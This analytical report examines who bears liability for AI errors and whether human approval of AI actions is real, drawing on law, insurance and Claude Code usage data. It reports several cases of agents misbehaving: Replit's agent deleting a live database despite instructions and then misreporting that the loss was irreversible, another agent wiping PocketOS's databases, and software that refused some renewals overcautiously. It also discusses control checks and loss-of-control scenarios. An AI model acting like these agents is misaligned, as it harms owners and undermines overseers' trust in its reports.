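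Radiologists remain partly because their work is broader than the eye test, and not only because manufacturers have not offered to pay. The eye test checks for one disease, whereas a chest scan ordered for pneumonia may also show a tumour or a broken rib. A manufacturer can test software for the eye test thoroughly in a single trial, and price the risk. Software has begun to do similarly narrow tasks in radiology without a doctor. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for software that reports chest X-rays by itself if it finds nothing abnormal, and passes the rest to a radiologist.

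### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient photographs a pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners but not controlled substances, and it cannot start or change a treatment.

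The terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and they remove the doctor in stages:

| Stage | What doctors review | Can they stop a bad renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Yes |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | No, though they can contact the patient |
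| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | No |

Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor at every stage, and patients can ask for a doctor. The agreement lists several things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no score the software must reach before review becomes lighter.

One clause covers doctors who approve in name only. A prescription normally carries a prescriber's name, and Utah promised not to discipline a doctor for relying on the software if the doctor's only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber" and the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The state thus expected doctors to lend their names to decisions they did not make. The clause is the reverse of a crumple zone, at least for professional discipline, because it protects the doctor from blame. Patients keep all their rights to sue.

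Who would pay after a successful lawsuit is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a JAMA Health Forum article. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* later listed a change to the terms "to clarify liability". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says the courts have not worked out whether an AI company is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

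The doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months into the trial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is longer than the small number in the first stage might suggest. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the doctors were in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work".

Results from the first five months suggest that the doctors' review was more than a formality. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it. The software turned down the remaining 28% of requests, and the doctors thought about 31% of those refusals were overcautious.

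Those 22 renewals are most at risk when doctors stop checking beforehand. They may not be dangerous, since the state's slides describe the risks in disputed cases as generally mild, and doctors also disagree when they review one another. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The state medical board has tried to keep doctors involved. Its members learned of the trial from news reports, and 11 of them asked the state to halt it because of side effects and drug interactions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state refused, partly because doctors were still reviewing the renewals, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The programme was designed to phase out that review. By October, four companies had AI pilot programmes in Utah (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

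### Officials who must stay in the decision

Governments tend to require an official to oversee software that helps decide on matters such as benefits, bail or child protection. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some let the machine advise as long as an official has the final say, and others call for the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

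Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms well, which the evidence does not support. In experiments, people show automation bias and also override good recommendations. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is especially easy to satisfy, because an agency can add an official who clicks a button. Requiring meaningful involvement is better in principle, but the policies seldom explain how an agency would achieve or prove it. Green concludes that human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

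This fits the expectation that vague requirements for human involvement produce approval in name only. However, Green reviewed the rules and other people's experiments, and did not measure how long officials spend on each case. Some officials with enough time and knowledge probably catch errors. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then letting the public and its representatives decide whether to accept it.

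Courts can also examine whether the person who signed off on a decision actually made it. European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case before the European Court of Justice, SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the restriction by having an employee confirm what the score implies.

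### Liability or safety

None of these fields offers a clean test of liability alone, but the cases differ in how well each explanation fits.

| Field | Who pays for the machine's errors | What happened to the human | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxis | The company | Left the car | Safety record and labour cost |
| Tesla Autopilot | Driver and company share | Stayed, sometimes nominally | Limits of the software; the driver also shares the blame |
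| German driverless cars | The keeper's insurer | Mostly still at the wheel | Readiness of the technology |
| Second airline pilot | The airline, as before | Stayed, with real control | Safety evidence, with some union pressure |
| Diabetic eye screening | The manufacturer | No doctor reads the images | Liability transfer and trial results together |
| Utah renewals | Unsettled | Still reviewing, due to leave | State permission |
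| Radiology | Mostly the doctor and hospital | Stayed | Breadth of the task, and liability |

Transferring liability to the manufacturer seems to matter most when the person using the machine cannot judge its answer. A family doctor cannot read a retinal photograph, so the manufacturer's promise to accept liability removes a good reason to refuse the software. A taxi company that builds and runs its own cars has nobody to make such a promise to, and its decision to remove the driver depends on how often the cars crash and how much drivers cost. Neither company removed the human because of a liability rule alone.

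Radiology could soon provide a cleaner test. If a manufacturer offered to pay for missed findings on apparently normal chest X-rays at some hospitals but not at others using the same software, safety would be unlikely to explain any difference in how many radiologists stopped reading those X-rays.

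## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

The maker of the diabetic eye test promised to pay for its errors, but AI agents seldom come with such a promise. When an agent answers customers or orders stock, usually a developer has built the model, a company deploys the agent and a user gives it instructions. If the agent makes an expensive mistake, each party has a reason to blame another.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

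In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Another page on the site gave the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund part of the fare.

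In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. It found negligent misrepresentation, because a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity".

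The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without producing them. But the reasoning is conventional, and under it the airline would have owed the same money even if an employee had approved the chatbot's answer. When Moffatt complained, Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Such an update costs much less than having staff check the chatbot's answers.

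California has since adopted a similar principle in *California AB 316* (2025), which bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It probably changed little, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with that argument.

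Defendants in California can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The second argument can give a developer a reason to want its customers to keep a human in the loop, because the developer can then blame the customer's reviewer. The customer would gain much less in court by blaming that reviewer, because an employer generally has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work.

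### An order for 400,000 hinges

Suppose a furniture maker needs 400 brass hinges at €2 each and tells its AI purchasing agent to buy them. The supplier sells hinges in boxes of 1,000. The agent mistakes a box for a single hinge and orders 400 boxes, so the bill is €800,000 instead of €800, and the supplier does not accept returns.

Under contract law, the furniture maker will probably have to pay. It gave the agent the power to place orders, and the supplier was entitled to rely on them. Most American states have a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The furniture maker could avoid paying if the supplier knew that the order was a mistake, and an order for 400,000 hinges from a small workshop should raise suspicion. But the supplier's own software may have accepted the order before anyone saw it.

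In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court looked at what the winning side's programmer had known, since programs cannot know anything, and refused to cancel the trades on the ground of mistake.

The furniture maker would still owe the full bill if a clerk had clicked "approve" without reading the order. The click might even hurt the furniture maker, because the supplier could point out that a person had confirmed the quantity. Contract law thus works like the third column of the insurance example, where the manager bears the cost of an error no matter who signed.

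The furniture maker still may not want a person to check every order. If it places 10,000 orders a year and one in 200,000 is ruinous, it should expect to lose €800,000 once every 20 years, or €40,000 a year on average. Checking every order at €5 each would cost €50,000 a year, which is more than the expected loss. If only 100 orders a year exceed €10,000, checking each of those carefully for €50 would cost €5,000 a year and should catch the hinge order. It therefore makes sense to set a spending limit that the agent can't exceed unless a person carefully reviews the order and approves it.

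The furniture maker could sue the developer for negligence to recover its loss. It would have to prove that the developer was careless, and courts in many countries rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Business software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the furniture maker pays €6,000 a year, such a cap would limit it to less than 1% of the €800,000. The developer could also argue that the furniture maker was partly at fault because it set no spending limit.

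Negligence claims are more promising for people injured by a professional who was using AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a British expert group concluded that the usual test of medical negligence still applies. Hospital trusts also can't pass their duty of care to a software supplier. Clyde & Co stresses that clinicians must understand the technology and use their own judgement. A doctor's careful review would therefore help a hospital defend itself more than a hurried signature would, especially if the software recorded that the doctor had opened the file for only ten seconds.

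### Workday and the recruiters

A developer can also face claims from people who never bought its product. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday for discrimination over its recruitment software, which ranks and screens candidates. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

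More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider groups that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Most applicants would have too little at stake to sue a large company alone.

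Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters and hiring managers at other companies chose whom to reject. That defence is good if the recruiters read the applications, but much weaker if they looked only at the candidates the software ranked highest, because the software would then have made most of the rejections.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, since most applications end that way. The court would need to know whether older applicants fared worse where the features were on, but the data Workday handed over do not include ages.

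If Workday wins because recruiters formally made the decisions, other vendors will have good reason to leave final approval to their customers. Those customers may then be unable to shift the blame to anyone else. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

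New York City's law on hiring software requires an annual audit for bias, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. This gives employers an incentive to conclude that their recruiters make the real decisions, because they can then avoid the audit without having to prove it.

### Europe's new product liability rules

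Someone injured by a defective product does not normally have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that start date one day earlier.

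The directive addresses the unpredictability that worried Matthias. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, victims need only show that one is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. Manufacturers cannot limit their liability to victims by contract. However, they can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and AI developers will probably rely on this defence.

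The directive does not help the furniture maker, because only people can claim under it, not companies. Even people cannot claim for a purely financial loss or for lost data that anyone used for work. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in April. A European company in that position would get nothing under the directive, though a family whose agent destroyed its only copies of valuable digital files might have a claim. If the purchasing agent bought the wrong cleaning chemical and it burned a worker, the worker could claim for the injury, provided a software defect had caused it.

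The directive also makes nominal approval less useful to developers. A manufacturer must pay the victim in full even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, whereas in Florida, Tesla owed less because the driver was partly to blame. A developer therefore can't reduce what it owes the burned worker by pointing to a purchasing clerk who approved the order, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the clerk's employer. Under the directive, manufacturers are also expected to allow for users who lose concentration, as many people do when they approve requests all day.

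An exception applies if the victims were at fault. If an agent asks its user to confirm every risky step, its developer could argue that a user who confirmed a harmful step was partly to blame. Consumers may therefore see more confirmation requests, even for steps they have no way of judging.

### Oversight duties and a withdrawn proposal

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a company had broken certain duties, courts would have presumed that its fault caused the AI's harmful output. Those duties included building high-risk systems that people could oversee effectively, so a victim could have used a lack of real human control to win compensation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the withdrawal makes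 the product liability rules more important. But those rules replace only part of the directive because they do not cover discrimination, for example.

The EU AI Act still requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, resist automation bias, reject outputs and stop the systems. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties come closer to requiring a real human decision than any other rule discussed here, but they set no minimum time for each case and usually allow a person to supervise without approving every action.

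These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The industry federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. A purchasing agent that orders hinges is not on the high-risk list, so its owner will not need a reviewer even after those dates.

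### What developers ask of their customers

Some developers require human review in their terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance before it becomes final. The requirement covers consumer services but not dealings between businesses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and medicine without human review.

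Anthropic's rule requires a qualified reviewer, which most laws don't. But a developer can't easily tell whether a customer's doctor read the output or just clicked past it, and has little commercial reason to find out. If something goes wrong, the developer can say the customer broke the terms. A customer that only wants to comply on paper can do so with a quick sign-off.

### How insurers are responding

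Until recently, many companies probably had some insurance against AI errors without knowing it, because their ordinary policies did not mention AI. Insurers are now removing that coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offers three optional clauses that exclude injury, property damage or harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who says these clauses set off an "AI exclusion boom". One likely motive is a rise in lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related cases more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

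The insurer Berkley goes further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It also excludes claims about inadequate AI policies and training, according to the trade magazine Rough Notes. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators have approved many insurers' requests to exclude AI, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

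Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies without excluding AI, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) identifies a gap in coverage. These policies usually pay after a security breach, and there is no breach when an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed, with access that its owner gave it. The furniture maker's cyber insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the hinges.

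Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL also sell specialist insurance against some failures of AI models. The start-up Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If that works, the furniture maker could buy control and insurance together without keeping a human in the loop.

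Insurers could also make human control a condition of cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes policy clauses under which a company's AI governance affects whether the insurer pays, as well as the price of cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that insurers are starting to look for a human in the loop, though AI governance does not yet seem to be a standard test. Insure Your Agent, an unsigned trade guide, warns companies to watch for wording that limits cover to actions with "human review and approval prior to execution". The guide is weak evidence, and it is hard to find an insurer that publishes such a requirement.

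A condition like that could have real force, because after a large loss the insurer has a financial reason to examine the agent's records and argue that a three-second click was not a review. Few others who might check an approval have as much to gain by showing that it was only a formality.

Insurance with no conditions attached can remove a company's reason for review. Suppose the furniture maker's policy pays for everything above the first €20,000 of a ruinous order. One such order every 20 years would cost the company an average of €1,000 a year, so it would no longer spend €5,000 a year on careful checks. To keep the checks in place, the insurer would have to require them or cut the annual premium by more than €4,000 for companies that carry them out.

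### A brake or a running cost

The rules differ in how much a company gains from a signature with no real review behind it.

| Rule | Does nominal approval help? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | No, the company owes the same | Spending limits and real review of large orders |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, if the approver works for another company | Developers leave the last click to customers |
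| New York City's hiring law | Yes, it can avoid the audit | Recruiters keep the final say on paper |
| EU product liability | Only if the victim approved the action | Safer products and more requests to confirm |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Less, because overseers need competence and authority | Trained overseers for high-risk systems |
| Developers' terms | Yes, because developers rarely see the review | Quick sign-offs |
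| Insurance without conditions | No, but real review doesn't help much either | The company pays the premium and drops the human |

The California Senate committee argues that the risk of liability leads companies to test and monitor their systems, while immunity discourages careful planning. The opposing view is that companies will treat errors as a running cost, as stores do with shoplifting. McMullin thinks some insurers will charge an extra premium for AI risks instead of excluding them. European lawmakers expected their stricter product liability rules to "encourage the roll-out and uptake" of AI. They were probably right that businesses invest more readily when they know what they might owe.

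For small, scattered errors, the second view is more convincing. Suppose a chatbot saves an airline C$5 on each conversation that an employee would otherwise have handled. The C$812 that Moffatt won would cancel the savings from about 160 conversations, so the airline would still save money unless more than about one conversation in 160 ended in a similar award. Most customers would never sue over a few hundred dollars.

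Large losses are harder to treat as a running cost. If an agent orders €800,000 of hinges for a company with €300,000 in assets, the company can't pay, so its owners have a strong reason to limit what the agent can spend. But the company can't lose more than it has. If the order were for €8 million, the supplier would bear the rest of the loss, so liability gives the owners less reason to prevent such an order than the damage would justify. Insurers worry most about a flaw in one widely used model that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. They can cover many unrelated accidents because only a few happen in any year, but they can't easily cover one that happens to all their customers on the same day. Large losses like these are the most likely to make companies hold agents back, though possibly by giving agents fewer permissions rather than by hiring people to check them.

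## How much approval people still give AI agents

Companies that fear an expensive mistake can restrict what an agent may do or have a person approve its actions. Coding agents, which write and run software, leave the best records of how much approval people give. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until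 it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users don't always interrupt as a safety check. In a large sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have been relaxed about approvals from the start.

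About 73% of actions by customers' agents appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the records and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower.

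Anthropic's logs cover only its own models, and nearly half of the customers' actions were in software engineering. Customers may also review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it. Most importantly, the logs record that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether they read the command or whom they expected to be blamed if it went wrong.

### Whether approvers notice a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm, gave them coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in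 a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

The insurance example assumed that nominal approval catches no errors, but these testers caught about one in seven. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer who would have to explain a wiped database might read more carefully. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer without stopping. But real users don't seem much more vigilant than the testers, since a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

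People reject more of an agent's requests when the requests are easier to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that the same people are still able to refuse a request.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It did not offer to pay for the agent's errors, so a transfer of liability does not explain the change. Anthropic gave safety and convenience as its reasons. Teams that used the new mode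 completed about 25% more code changes, although the teams keenest to adopt it may have been more productive anyway.

### What Google and its rivals report

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind gave a different measure in October 2026, alongside *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model. By that measure, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

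Roughly one change in eight needed neither. Steering could mean redesigning a change or typing a one-line correction, so the 88% doesn't measure careful approval.

Other companies mostly count how much their engineers use AI. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. A target like Meta's gives engineers a reason to accept an agent's work, regardless of who is accountable for the errors.

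### After an agent breaks something

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin was able to restore the data.

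Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, and worked on easier recovery and a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. None of these changes required a person to approve each command. That was sensible, because Lemkin had given a clear instruction and the agent still had the access it needed to violate it. However, the changes applied only to Replit, and a different coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases nine months later.

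The facts of Amazon's outages are harder to establish. Fortune cites a Financial Times report that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had an outage in December after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon called this a "user error" and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail site in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the phrase disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off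 on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon said it had introduced no such approval requirement. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon accepted that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have.

The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. An engineer who follows a tool's wrong advice may be showing automation bias even if a person typed every line of code. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. But the press reports relied partly on a draft, and the phrase may have been removed because it was wrong.

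Amazon did add other checks. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that a 90-day reset covered about 335 systems, including those for orders and payments. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that the "controlled friction" would apply to the most important parts of the retail site, according to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*. The reset would have ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have announced an extension. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, which may have left fewer experienced people to review changes.

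Amazon therefore tightened its checks where a failure would do the most damage, as we would expect from the insurance example, but only temporarily. Replit's technical barriers are more likely to last because they don't take up employees' time.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

A lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for it, even if software drafted it, whereas developers can often blame a bad change partly on colleagues or the tool. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, but a lawyer can usually catch a fake one by looking it up. Lawyers therefore have the information and authority that many claims reviewers and targeting officers lack, so if strong personal blame produces real review anywhere, it should do so with court filings.

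The penalties can be heavy. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an expert called the amount the highest of its kind in Canada. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

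When the first widely reported case of AI-invented material in a legal filing appeared in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

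That total can only rise, and it doesn't measure how often people who use AI make these mistakes. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all use of AI in court filings. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 1% contain a fake case. If they file 100,000 the next year and only 0.3% do, the number of bad filings triples from 100 to 300 even though the error rate has fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably got better at spotting fakes, which would also raise the total.

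Many of the people caught are not lawyers. In October the legal-data company Vaquill (2026) counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% of British entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers, but Lee warns that these shares do not show which group errs more often.

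Still, the American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. Fear of discipline does not make every lawyer check, but it may work on most of them, since 361 cases would be about one for every 3,600 of the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States.

The risk of filing unchecked citations may look small to a busy lawyer. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, and a median payment of $3,000 in the 158 entries with a significant dollar figure. Suppose checking every citation in a filing takes $500 of a lawyer's time. A $3,000 payment would make checking worthwhile only if courts caught and fined more than one in six unchecked filings. For a suspension that cost $100,000 in lost work, the threshold would be one in 200, which may be why the threat of suspension matters more than the typical fine.

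New cases may be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, although he may still find more from recent months. He largely credits better AI models rather than more careful lawyers. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves over time would help to separate these explanations, because better models should reduce fake citations in both groups, whereas fear of losing a licence should affect only the lawyers.

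Some courts have responded by asking for another assurance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. Lawyers already had to check this, so the rule may mainly make carelessness easier to punish.

### Two forecasts of who keeps control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and institutions to stay in charge of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing organisations to use them. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring, access limits and fail-safes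 as well as direct approval. They argue that companies will want this control because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, that dependence weakens. For example, a state that can tax AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Institutions that keep humans involved lose out to competitors that don't, and each change makes the next one easier. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become irreversible even if every step looked sensible to whoever took it.

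Narayanan and Kapoor can count the automated check in Anthropic's new default as a form of control, since people designed it and can switch it off, while Kulveit and colleagues can see it as another decision that people have stopped making, for reasons of speed and quality that are hard to dispute.

So far, the data on who holds authority fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Administrators can turn the automatic mode off, Google's engineers still steer most changes, and Amazon slowed its engineers down when it chose to. But approval of individual actions is declining quickly, mostly for the reasons that Kulveit and colleagues give. A year of coding logs cannot test their larger claims about economies and states. It is also easy to give up approval in coding, because developers can run a program to see whether it works.

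Evidence from other kinds of work would be a better test. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals and banks that supervise agents properly should do at least as well as those that don't. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, careful institutions should lose customers or keep their reviewers in name only.

### How agents differ from weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because its dynamics are different. One difference is how many decisions each person has to review. Even on the first day of the war with Iran, American forces could in principle divide the review of targets among many people. But a single developer using a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, too many for even a conscientious person to give each one much thought.

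Most of an agent's actions are also reversible, unlike a missile strike. At one minute each, reviewing all 998,481 actions in Anthropic's sample would take about 16,600 hours. Reviewing only the 0.8% that seemed irreversible would take about 133 hours. A company could do that if its software correctly identified the irreversible actions. Replit's agent was wrong about whether its own deletion was reversible, so the software needs to rely on something other than the agent's own assessment.

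An agent's mistake usually harms private parties, such as its owner or the owner's customers. They have contracts and records, and they can sue or take their business elsewhere, which the families in Minab could not do. This should make companies more careful than armies about errors that customers notice. But a private loss rarely leads to a public inquiry, and a company can keep the cause secret. Outsiders know about the wording in Amazon's draft only because somebody showed it to reporters.

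Slow approvals can put a software company behind its competitors in a few months, whereas an army may not learn until a war that its approvals were too slow. The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google’s New Code Now AI-Generated* cites a Bloomberg report that Google was trying to unify its coding projects as concern grew that competitors, especially Anthropic, were gaining ground.
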